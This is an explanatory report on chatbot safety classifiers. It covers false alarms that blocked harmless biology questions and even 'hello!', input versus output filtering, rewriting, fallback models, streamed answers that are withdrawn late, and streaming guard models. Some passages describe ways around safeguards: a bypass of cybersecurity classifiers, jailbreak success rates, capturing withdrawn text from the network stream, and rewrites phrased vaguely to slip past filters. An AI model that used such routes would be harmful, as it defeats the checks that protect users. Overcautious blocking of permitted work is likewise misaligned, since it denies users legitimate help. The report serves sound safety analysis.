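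Complaints began within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation. He wrote that the classifier reacted to the first message of nearly every session on his account, including one where he typed only "hello!" Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that the word "cancer" triggered the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes one of its journalists getting the same result with the question "What is protein?", although the question worked normally soon afterwards.

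*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports one user's measurement of the problem on 120 exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

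The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. Anthropic had said at the launch that Fable 5 would pass most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later confirmed that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. Most of these false alarms were therefore harmless questions blocked by design, and blocking them does not establish the user's conclusion that the classifier could not tell a school lesson from research.

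That rule cannot explain the "hello!" case, since Famulare wrote that no files or code were loaded at the time. Fable 5's checks also cover a user's stored memory, so something saved from his earlier work might have been the cause, but the bug report does not show whether it was.

Anthropic agreed to make a different safeguard visible after planning one that would, without telling the user, have weakened answers about building advanced AI models. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The spokesperson also warned that there might be more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers, and said it was working to reduce them.

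Coding with Fable 5 did get worse for a while. Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company explained that it deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. It had made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, it said.

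In August, Anthropic improved how the classifier handles biology requests. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests passed to the other model fell by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results and symptoms now reach Fable 5 much more often, but it still does not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design.

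A false alarm can also cost money. To discourage organized attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before Fable 5 writes anything, including requests about biology. It says the categories it charges for have its lowest false alarm rates, as of September 2026.

Google's users had similar complaints. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) relays a report from Google's support forum that the Gemini app treated a question about converting a document to Markdown (a simple text format) as a security risk. The account is second-hand, and the blog is openly critical of AI products.

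Google AI Studio users have complained about its filters on Google's developer forum. In the thread *Content blocked bug*, one user writes that the filter reacts too often and unpredictably, even to text with nothing explicit in it. Because the whole answer disappears, writers can't tell which passage triggered the filter, so they keep regenerating the answer in the hope that one version gets through. The blocked attempts still use up tokens. In another thread, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a user who had valued Gemini as a creative tool complains that the filters have become so aggressive that they now block more than questionable content.

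## Choosing what to check and what to do after an alarm

How much a false alarm affects the user depends partly on choices outside the classifier. A company has to decide whether to check users' questions, the model's answers, or both. It also has to decide whether an alarm should make the service block the turn, withdraw text already on the screen, rewrite the answer, or pass the request to another model. In one test, moving a filter from the questions to the answers nearly doubled the share of turns that ended with a useful answer.

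### Questions, answers or both

That test comes from Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, judged each arrangement by what the user ended up seeing. They used two main measures:

usefulness = turns in which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer ÷ all turns

harmful exposure = turns in which the user sees a harmful answer ÷ all turns

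A blocked turn adds to neither score, so a service that blocked everything would get zero on both. A refusal that responds to the particular request counts as useful, but a stock refusal does not.

Annotators wrote 1,250 English messages about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, roughly half of them harmful. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one without a filter. People then rated every message and answer on a four-step scale, and the researchers counted the top two, medium and high, as harmful. The filter was Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's own classifier, with its threshold also set at medium.

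| What the filter checks | Turns blocked, of 1,250 | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 94.00% | 3.68% |
| Answers only | 120 | 85.68% | 2.40% |
| Questions only | 622 | 47.84% | 1.28% |
| Questions and answers | 651 | 45.84% | 0.96% |

Checking answers preserved far more usefulness because the models already gave harmless answers to 581 of the 618 harmful questions. An input filter acts before the model answers, so it also stops questions the model would have declined. The filter caught about 94 percent of the harmful questions, but about 95 percent of all the questions it stopped had received a harmless answer when the filter was off.

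An input filter also cannot catch a harmful answer to a harmless message, which happened nine times. One message said only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. GPT-4 replied by describing how the device crushes fingers and breaks bones, and the annotators rated the reply as medium violence.

The gap in usefulness looks smaller for people who ask harmless questions. Checking only questions blocked 41 harmless ones, while checking only answers blocked the replies to 26. Most of the useful answers that the input filter prevented were replies to harmful questions, and many of those were presumably careful refusals. Losing such a reply could matter a great deal to someone who wrote about self-harm, though it may not matter to someone who typed an insult.

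### What the answer filter caught

The filter did much worse on answers than on questions. The models wrote 46 harmful answers, and users would still have seen 30 of them, so

harmful answers caught = 46 − 30 = 16

harmless answers blocked = 120 − 16 = 104

The filter therefore missed about two-thirds of the harmful answers, and 87 percent of its blocks removed answers that people had rated harmless. The number of useful answers fell by exactly 104, from 1,175 to 1,071, which confirms the second figure. Some of the removed answers may have been borderline, because "harmless" here includes text with a low severity rating. Hu and colleagues also report a false positive rate of only 2.08 percent, or 26 turns, but that figure counts only blocks after harmless questions. In total, the filter removed four times as many harmless answers.

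By the same counts, checking answers stopped 16 harmful answers and 104 useful ones, or 6.5 useful answers for each harmful one. Checking questions as well stopped another 18 harmful answers and another 498 useful ones, or about 28 useful answers for each harmful one.

If the service streamed the answers and then withdrew the flagged ones, exposure could be as high as 3.68 percent, the same as with no filter, and users would still lose the 104 harmless answers.

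### Other evidence on placement

Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 5,654 messages from ToxicChat, a public collection. They used a publicly available filter, took the answers from GPT-5, and had AI models instead of people rate those answers. Only about 13 percent of the messages were toxic, so the differences were smaller.

| What the filter checks | Usefulness | Harmful exposure |
|---|---|---|
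| Nothing | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Answers only | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Questions only | 84.31% | 0.28% |
| Questions and answers | 83.20% | 0.19% |

About half of the messages came from the filter's training data, but the order was the same on the other half.

The researchers also replayed two days of real traffic, a total of 150,454 messages. When they checked only answers instead of both questions and answers, the share of turns blocked fell from 0.149 to 0.114 percent. This meant about 52 fewer blocks and about two more harmful answers displayed. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the messages, so the harm ratings came from software that nobody had checked against human judgments.

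Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, found a similar effect in models that process images as well as text. They retrained an existing filter to recognize harmful answers instead of harmful requests. With the LLaVA model, this reduced the share of harmless answers the filter stopped from 63 to 11 percent, but raised the share of harmful answers it missed from 0.3 to 9.5 percent. Li and Zhan's own filter did better on both measures, but its over-refusal rate was still 58 percent on harmless questions that sound dangerous.

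The Microsoft comparison does not separate the effect of the filter's placement from the effect of its strictness. The filter had the same threshold everywhere, so it blocked about five times as many turns when it read questions as when it read answers. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem in their first comparison of Anthropic's classifiers by setting each system's threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of the same collection of ordinary conversations. Their comparison also included the exchange classifier, a kind of filter that Hu and colleagues did not test.

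Checking only the final answer is also a poor choice for an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email or deleting files. By the time the answer reaches the filter, the agent may already have acted. Microsoft therefore lets developers check the user's message, the action the agent proposes, the data that comes back, and the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person's approval before sensitive actions such as cancellations and edits.

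In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested such checks on four models. The agents took unsafe actions in 10.6 percent of runs without a check, 8.1 percent when a filter judged only their text, and 7.7 percent when it judged the proposed action. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, so the better argument for checking actions is that many cannot be undone.

### Rewriting the answer

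A service can also try to replace a flagged answer. In Hu and colleagues' version, small classifiers first sort the user's message by subject and by whether it should get a safe answer or a refusal. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, then writes the replacement, and the original filter checks it. If the filter flags the replacement too, the service blocks the turn.

On the 1,250 messages, rewriting raised usefulness from 85.68 to 95.04 percent and cut blocked turns from 120 (9.60 percent) to 3 (0.24 percent). Reviewers rated all 117 replacements harmless and relevant. Usefulness was slightly higher than with no filter, because rewriting turned some harmful answers into harmless ones.

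Harmful exposure stayed at 2.40 percent, with the same 30 harmful answers displayed. The filter had never flagged them, so the rewriting model never received them. Rewriting reduces the usefulness lost to false alarms but doesn't help with harmful answers the filter misses. In the ToxicChat test, usefulness also rose, from 92.55 to 95.99 percent, but users would have seen the same 35 harmful answers.

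The usefulness figure also makes the system look better than it is, because it counts tailored refusals as successes. The system sent 37 of the 120 flagged answers to be rewritten and the other 83 to be replaced with refusals. Only 16 of the 120 were harmful, so at least 67 of those 83 were harmless. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were unintelligent. The original answer, which counted as useful, explained why this was false, citing access to education, economic opportunity and discrimination. The replacement also counted as useful, though it was only a short notice that the request violated a policy against stereotypes, with a suggestion to explore the evidence.

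The researchers read 109 of the replacements closely. Rewritten answers averaged 248 words, down from 382, and often used vaguer language to get past the filter. When a user asked about dating apps for people with particular sexual interests, the rewritten answer kept the advice on privacy and meeting in public places but left out the apps' names.

Some replacements on subjects close to self-harm had lost something more important: the hotline numbers or other crisis resources in the original. Hu and colleagues could not say how often this happened. The way they prepared the rewriting instructions may help explain it. For the ToxicChat version, a program repeatedly revised the instructions and scored the results roughly as follows, with extra penalties for empty or clearly harmful text:

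score = 0.6 × passes the filter + 0.3 × relevance + 0.1 × harmlessness

A hotline number adds little to such a score, but the words around it might trigger the filter. The losses occurred in the internal version, whose exact formula may have been different. Hu and colleagues recommend special rules and human oversight for sensitive subjects. For example, a service could add crisis contacts from a fixed list after the rewriting model has finished.

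The choice of rewriting model matters too. Verma and colleagues compared three ways of repairing 426 answers that had scored too low on a test of eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. They allowed up to three attempts at each repair, and an AI model rated how useful the results were.

| Method | Answers that then passed | Average usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
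| The same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-trained model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers had averaged 4.70. The separate model's rewrites almost always passed but were noticeably less useful. The original model's revisions preserved usefulness, although 21 of them scored worse than before. Very few answers in the wider study had failed on safety, so these results are better evidence about rewriting in general than about repairing dangerous text.

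### Passing the request to another model

A service can also send the user's request to a less capable model. This is safer if the danger comes from the first model's abilities. When a classifier stops Claude Fable 5 on a biology question, Anthropic's app normally sends the question to Opus 5, which could give an attacker less help. It sends requests about cyberattack techniques to Opus 4.8. These models have their own safeguards, so they may also decline.

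With this arrangement, a user who triggers a false alarm usually gets a weaker answer instead of none, which makes a very broad filter easier to tolerate. Anthropic says the alternative to launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked was to delay its general release by weeks or months. Hu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so their results include no figures for its usefulness or exposure.

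Users need to know about the switch, or they may take the weaker answer for the best the first model can do. Anthropic's app displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn automatic switching off, an alarm pauses the conversation instead. Fortune reported that Anthropic's hidden limit on help with building AI models caused a major backlash within hours of Fable 5's release. The company replaced the limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction on these requests.

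When an extra safety check delays an answer from some of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the user may get the option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

Developers who build on Claude have to enable switching to a second model themselves. They can let Anthropic's service choose the second model based on the kind of alarm, or name up to three models for it to try in order. The switch happens only when a classifier stops a response, not when an ordinary server error occurs. If the second model is overloaded, the classifier's stop remains in effect.

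If the service streams its answers, the second model continues from the text already sent. Nothing has to be withdrawn, but the user can still see any harmful text sent before the alarm. If the service doesn't stream, the second model starts the answer again from the beginning.

### Removing the stopped turn

A stopped request can block later answers, because the app normally sends the conversation so far with each new message. If the stopped request is still there, the classifier checks it again and may stop the next answer too, even if the new question is harmless. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, or to clear the whole conversation, and warns that the stops will otherwise continue. Sending the same request to the same model again usually fails as well.

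A developer who switches models can keep the turn that set off the classifier if the conversation stays with the second model. For about an hour after the switch, Anthropic's service sends later requests straight to the model that answered, which avoids attempts that would probably fail. The app also stays on the second model for the rest of the conversation, so after a single false alarm the user may keep getting weaker answers on unrelated subjects. They can switch back to Fable 5, but the old request may set off the classifier again unless they edit it.

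### Setting an exposure limit

Every arrangement trades usefulness against exposure, so Hu and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much harmful exposure it will accept. It then chooses the most useful arrangement that stays within the limit:

choose the arrangement with the highest usefulness for which harmful exposure ≤ limit

For the arrangements that filter and block, the 1,250 messages give these results:

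| Exposure limit | Most useful arrangement within the limit | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2.40% or higher | Check answers only | 85.68% |
| 1.28% to just under 2.40% | Check questions only | 47.84% |
| 0.96% to just under 1.28% | Check both | 45.84% |
| Below 0.96% | None of those tested | – |

If the company can also rewrite answers, rewriting replaces blocking in the first row and raises usefulness to 95.04 percent. Rewriting leaves exposure at 2.40 percent, so the other rows don't change. A company with a stricter limit would need a better filter or a model that writes fewer harmful answers. Even an arrangement that meets the limit may be unsuitable if checking adds too much delay.

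The boundaries in the table are less exact than they look because 30 harmful answers are a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.40 percent figure runs from 1.69 to 3.41 percent. If a company wanted the whole interval to fall below a limit of 3 percent, checking only the answers would not qualify. It would qualify if a test ten times as large found the same rate, because the interval would then run from about 2.1 to 2.7 percent. The choice affects usefulness so much that the larger test would probably be worth paying for.

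A company also has to measure exposure on traffic like its own. When the filter checks only answers,

harmful exposure = share of answers that are harmful × share of those that the filter misses

Exposure is the share of answers that are harmful multiplied by the share of those that the filter misses. In the Microsoft test, it was 3.68 percent × 30/46 = 2.40 percent. If only one answer in 1,000 were harmful, which may be closer to ordinary use, the same miss rate would give an exposure of about 0.065 percent. Safety training lowers the share of harmful answers, and a better filter lowers the miss rate.

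A single limit for all kinds of harm would treat a nasty insult and instructions for a weapon as equally bad. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and policy area, and a company can apply the exposure rule in the same way. For insults, where a miss does limited damage, it might check only the answers. For biological weapons, it might check both questions and answers and accept many more false alarms.

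## Deciding when the user sees the text

Even if a filter catches every harmful answer, users may still read some of them if the app displays text before the filter has checked it. A company can hold the whole answer until the check is finished, release it in pieces that have each passed a check, or show each token as it is generated and remove the text later if the filter flags it.

Suppose a model writes a 480-token answer at 60 tokens a second, and the answer turns harmful halfway through. The same filter produces quite different results on the screen depending on when the system shows the text to the user.

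| Design | First words appear after | Harmful text the user can see | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 8 seconds, plus the check | None | Block |
| Release checked pieces of 10 tokens | About 0.2 seconds | None, if the filter flags the first harmful piece | Halt |
| Show at once, with an alarm up to 250 tokens late | Almost no time | Possibly all of it | Halt, or withdrawal if the app clears the text |

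In the last design, the model has only 240 tokens left to write when the answer turns harmful, so it may finish before the alarm arrives. DeepSeek's published procedure, in which the review starts after the answer is complete, is an extreme version of this design. (An app that releases checked pieces can also clear them after an alarm, but it then removes text that the filter had already passed.)

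### Microsoft's and Amazon's settings

Developers who rent OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud can choose between two of these designs. Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that in the default mode, the service collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and sends it only if it passes, so the answer arrives in chunks. In the other mode, Asynchronous Filter, the service sends each token immediately while the filter runs in parallel. If the filter detects a violation, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

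Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and for any app that cannot remove text after showing it. It suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. It strongly recommends that developers who use the asynchronous mode add safeguards, such as redacting text that the filter flags after it has appeared on the screen.

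In an example from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends them one token at a time. It then sends a message with no new text, which rates characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in four categories: hate, self-harm, sex and violence. The next message covers the same characters, reports that they match protected material, and ends the stream. By then the app has received nearly 1,000 characters of the conversation that had not passed every filter.

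An app therefore can't treat the first "safe" rating as final. Each message also includes a check offset, which marks how far every filter has checked, and in this sample it was still 65 when the "safe" rating arrived. An app could display only the text before that position, but would then lose most of the speed that the asynchronous mode offers. The app also has to keep receiving messages after the model stops writing, because in another sample the last ratings arrived after the end of the answer.

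When Microsoft announced this mode, it planned to offer it only to "approved, trusted customers" and warned that some harmful text might get through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). Any customer can now turn it on, and speed is a strong incentive to do so. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a programming toolkit, tells developers whose answers arrive slowly and in big chunks that other users solved the problem by switching from the default filter to the asynchronous one. A developer who follows that advice may not realize that the app now needs a way to remove text.

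As of 2024, even the default mode could return unfiltered text. If the filter was down or took too long, Microsoft still completed the request and attached an error message saying the content had not been filtered. A developer who wanted to show only filtered text had to check for that message first.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers a similar choice for models on its Bedrock platform. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode scans every chunk before the user receives it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks only those that come after the filter flags a problem. The answer then stops partway, and the earlier chunks stay visible unless the developer's app clears them. The asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, because the service must mask text before sending it.

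Developers can adjust the size of the pieces for Bedrock's agents. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks, and a larger interval produces larger pieces and fewer checks.

### How much a user can read in 1,000 characters

English text averages about four characters per token, so 1,000 characters is about 250 tokens. For a window of c characters and a model that writes v tokens a second, the delay in seconds is

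delay = c / (4 × v)

A model that generates 60 tokens a second, or about 240 characters, takes about four seconds to produce 1,000 characters. About 170 words appear in that time, and an adult who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 16 of them. With Amazon's 50-character interval, the same model produces each piece in about a fifth of a second.

Microsoft states its guarantee in characters, not seconds, so a slower model gives the user more time to read harmful text before it is withdrawn. At 20 tokens a second, the same window lasts more than 12 seconds, long enough to read 50 words. A long, harmless opening makes the user less likely to read the harmful part, because the model writes about ten times as fast as a person reads and the user may be several paragraphs behind when that part appears.

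The delay calculation is a fair guide to what an unsuspecting user will read, assuming they read from top to bottom and save nothing. Someone who expects a withdrawal can keep all 170 words by recording the screen or running a program that reads the stream directly.

### Guards that read unfinished answers

The less text a filter needs, the sooner the service can release a piece or stop an answer. But a filter trained on complete answers does poorly on fragments. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to classify complete answers, then had it judge each answer after every token. This raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 92 to 98 percent, but lowered the share of its alarms that were correct from 92 to 68 percent.

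Frequent checking increases false alarms because each check is another chance to flag a harmless answer. If each check wrongly flags harmless text 0.5 percent of the time and the checks are independent, 16 checks produce a false alarm in 7.7 percent of harmless answers, and 160 checks in 55 percent. In practice neighboring checks tend to agree, so the increase is smaller, but a guard that checks after every token still needs a much lower error rate per check than one that checks after every sentence.

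Li, Sheng and colleagues trained their solution, the Streaming Content Monitor, on labels for individual words. They collected FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers, and had a language model mark the harmful sentences. A program then labeled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. The monitor scores each new token and stops the answer once it has counted k harmful ones. As k increased, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. The researchers suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

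Studies of these guards usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of harmful answers caught:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The monitor's F1, averaged over harmful and harmless answers, was above 95 percent. It stopped harmful answers after 18 percent of their tokens on average, and caught about half of them within the first tenth of their tokens. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18 percent is roughly 75 words, enough for the first step of some instructions. The test answers came from the same collection as the training data and were labeled automatically in the same way, so the monitor may do worse on other text.

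Kelp, from Alibaba, reads the protected model's internal activity, like the probes in Anthropic's filters. It also keeps a running memory of signs of danger. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025, *Kelp*) tested it on StreamGuardBench, which contains 268,000 requests and answers from ten open models. This lets each guard be tested on answers its own model wrote, rather than on text from other models or people. Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, which made a long answer less than 2 percent slower.

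In one test, Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5 to 2.0 percent. But the researchers replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, as if the user had seen none of it. If a service had streamed the same answers, users would have seen the text generated before each flag.

ADTGuard, a newer guard of the same type, chooses which of the model's layers to read at each token. It checks each token before releasing it, so the user sees the earlier tokens but never the one that triggers the alarm. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also show in *ADTGuard* how much the training labels matter. When they labeled every token of a harmful answer as harmful, including the innocent opening, the guard wrongly flagged 137 of 467 safe answers. When they gradually lowered the labels for the early tokens, it wrongly flagged 38. Misses rose from 10 to 31 of 533 harmful answers, a small increase compared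 with the drop in false alarms.

| Guard | Checks every | Test | Result | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Token | FineHarm | Average F1 above 95% | Not compared here |
| Kelp | Token | Two text sets from StreamGuardBench | F1 of 83% and 92% | 0.42 ms per token |
| ADTGuard | Token | The same two sets | F1 of 86% and 94% | 2.33 ms per token |
| SentGuard | Sentence | Five safety test sets | 90.5% of harmful answers caught within two sentences | 36 ms per answer at usual speeds |

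The scores are not a reliable ranking. Kelp scored only 60 and 88 percent on the two sets when Wei and colleagues tested it themselves, using a version of the Qwen model without chat training. They also warn that this kind of F1 score does not measure how early a guard raises an alarm. A guard gets the same credit for flagging the last word of a bomb recipe as for flagging the first.

### Checking one sentence ahead

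SentGuard checks whole sentences, or shorter chunks that end in punctuation, before the user sees them. While the model writes the third chunk, the guard checks the second and the user sees the first. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the guard on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Training on the partial conversations raised the share of harmful answers caught within two sentences from 61 to 89 percent on one test set.

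Across five test sets, SentGuard raised its first alarm at sentence 1.72 on average. Because it releases a sentence only after checking it, a user would typically have seen less than one sentence of an answer that it caught. It also wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers. Many of those were on sensitive subjects, so the rate on ordinary conversations should be lower, but a public chatbot could not withdraw anything close to that share of harmless answers.

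The researchers estimated the delay by replaying answers of 160 tokens, divided into 16 chunks. Each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every check, the total would be

16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds

At 60 tokens a second, the model needs about 167 milliseconds to write the next 10 tokens, so each check finishes while the model is still writing. Only the last check adds a delay, of 36 milliseconds. The total delay increases when the model writes faster than the guard can check, and reached 102.5 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second. Users also wait a fraction of a second for the first chunk.

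With a guard this fast, releasing text in checked pieces is almost as quick as showing it immediately. So the main argument for showing unchecked text is weaker than when Microsoft introduced its asynchronous mode, at least for services that can run a small guard close to the model. A large filter that takes half a second per check would still make the answer stutter.

### When the rest of the sentence changes the meaning

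Even a fast guard has to classify an answer before it is finished. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "how to overdose", which a guard may stop at the last word even if the answer is about preventing overdoses. A harmless opening can also lead to harmful text. One answer in the Streaming Content Monitor study began by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continued with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway.

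FreoStream deals with the first problem by adding a second check. A small guard model reads every token. When it flags one, a second version of the same model predicts a summary of how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer as a whole, and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The service stops the answer only if both versions find it unsafe.

With GPT-4o as the protected model, this reduced the share of harmless but sensitive requests that users would have seen refused from 28.4 to 7.2 percent, and the success rate of jailbreaks from 17.2 to 12.5 percent. Without the prediction step, the refusal rate for harmless requests went back up to 28.7 percent, but jailbreak success hardly changed, because that improvement came from additional training of the first guard.

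The second check takes time, and the model continues writing in the meantime. If the service keeps displaying text, the user may read the harmful passage before the check finishes. If it pauses the display, a harmless answer about overdoses is delayed for a moment, but that is much better than losing the answer.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a guard model that learns to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, so its developers don't need to label the exact word at which each answer turns harmful. StreamGuard stopped more harmful answers on time and missed fewer than a comparable guard trained to find that word. But when a service stops an answer because of what would probably have come next, it is hard to discover afterward whether the forecast was wrong.

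### Reasoning on the screen

Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, and some products display that reasoning. A filter that checks only the answer acts too late, because the user has already read the reasoning. In the case EshAlora described, part of Claude's reasoning stayed on the screen even though no answer appeared.

Refusing in the answer doesn't remove harmful content from the reasoning. According to the instructions for *ReasoningShield* (2025), a guard that checks reasoning, a model may decide to refuse after its reasoning has already exposed harmful content, which may be buried in a large amount of harmless text.

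*DeepSeek-R1* reports that on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 35.0 percent safe when the evaluation counted the reasoning and 58.0 percent when it counted only the answer. If both scores cover the same responses, R1 gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning in about 23 of every 100 cases. Hiding the reasoning would have protected users in those cases without any change to the model, but not in the 42 of every 100 where the answer was unsafe.

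A service that displays reasoning should therefore apply the same timing rules to it as to the answer. It can check the reasoning in pieces, as SentGuard does, or hold it until the answer is ready. Holding it is less attractive to users, who watch the reasoning partly to pass the time while they wait.

### What a late removal is worth

For dangerous instructions, stopping the answer protects much more than removing it afterward. If a filter stops a 4,000-character recipe after 1,000 characters, the last 3,000 never reach the user, and they may contain the most important steps. Clearing the first 1,000 from the screen adds little, because someone who wants the recipe can record the screen or read the network traffic, where Ablove and colleagues often found nearly complete answers. If the filter raises an alarm only after the whole recipe has appeared, removing it protects against a curious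 user but does little against a determined one.

Late removal helps even less with private information and copyrighted text. A user can read a phone number at a glance, so removing it two seconds later does not protect the person it belongs to. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that this protection may not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags after it has been shown.

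An insult does most of its harm when the user reads it. Removing it still helps, because the user won't see it again on returning to the conversation and a child who picks up the phone later won't find it. A missed insult usually does little harm, so showing text at once may be reasonable here. But withdrawing an insult can also draw attention to it. Seth Lazar's recording of Bing's threats was striking partly because the message vanished.

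Removing a reply may itself hurt someone in crisis. If a person writes about suicide and a sympathetic reply disappears halfway through, the stock message that replaces it may feel like a rejection. A false alarm can also remove a hotline number before the person has written it down. Removing a dangerous reply is still better than leaving it up, but avoiding either situation is worth a wait of several seconds. A service that detects signs of crisis in the user's messages therefore has good reason to hold the whole answer until it has been checked, even if it streams everything else. OpenAI already delays some biology and cybersecurity answers for an extra check, so a single product can use different timing for different subjects.

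Removing output is useless once an agent has acted on it. Streaming has no advantage for agents either, because nobody is reading along and the software can't carry out a command until the model has finished writing it. Checking the command first therefore delays it only by the length of the check, which would be a few hundredths of a second for a guard like SentGuard.

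## Judging the layers together and what a withdrawn answer proves

When a service removes an answer late, someone has already seen what the model wrote. Some observers conclude that the company is covering up for a model it never made safe, while others see a second safeguard doing its job.

### Two readings of the same event

The case for calling a withdrawn answer a cover-up is that the model wrote it, so training did not prevent it, and removing it does not change the model. A filter can hide how weak the training is. Behind DeepSeek's filter, R1 seemed to resist jailbreaks well, but anyone who downloaded the model lost that protection. A good filter may also weaken a company's incentive to improve the training, because fewer failures reach its customers. Tests of the finished product won't reveal weak training either, as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

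The opposing case is that no known training method prevents every harmful answer. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers still writes 1,000 harmful ones in every million. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on safeguards for open-weight models, calls the use of several redundant safeguards, or defense in depth, a standard principle of safety engineering. Engineers also call it the Swiss cheese model because every slice has holes, but harm gets through only where the holes line up. A layered system that streams its answers should therefore produce an occasional withdrawal. Training a model until it never needed the filter would probably also make it refuse many harmless requests.

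Since both readings predict some withdrawals, the strength of the evidence depends on how an observer came across the withdrawal. Suppose a badly trained model writes forbidden text in half of its answers to a certain question, a well-trained model does so once in 1,000 answers, and the filter withdraws all of it. Someone who asks the question once and sees a withdrawal has good evidence of bad training, because that result is 500 times as likely with the badly trained model. But if 10,000 people ask the question and one of them posts a recording, the recording is almost worthless as evidence. Even with the well-trained model, the chance that at least one of them sees a withdrawal is

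1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

Once an observer has ruled out a software fault and a reset by the model itself, a withdrawn answer shows that the model wrote the text and that a check outside the model flagged it after some of it had already appeared on the screen.

A withdrawn answer does not show that the model usually answers this way, because it may refuse on the next attempt. Nor does it show that the text was harmful. In Microsoft's test, most of the answers that the output filter blocked were harmless, and DeepSeek's chatbot withdrew accurate history. Even when the text was meant to be dangerous, its removal does not show that the instructions would have worked.

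### Why counting withdrawals measures neither layer

Withdrawals are the alarms that users can see. If a filter acts before any text appears, the stock message may look like a refusal. If it misses a harmful answer, the user sees what looks like an ordinary answer. Very different services can therefore produce the same number of withdrawals, as these invented figures for 1,000 answers show:

| Service | Harmful answers written | Blocked before display | Withdrawn | Harmful answers missed |
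|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training, good filter | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Poor training, poor filter | 100 | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| Poor training, good filter that usually acts early | 100 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Excellent training, oversensitive filter | 0 | 0 | 9, all harmless | 0 |

A company could eliminate withdrawals either by holding every answer until the check is finished or by switching the filter off.

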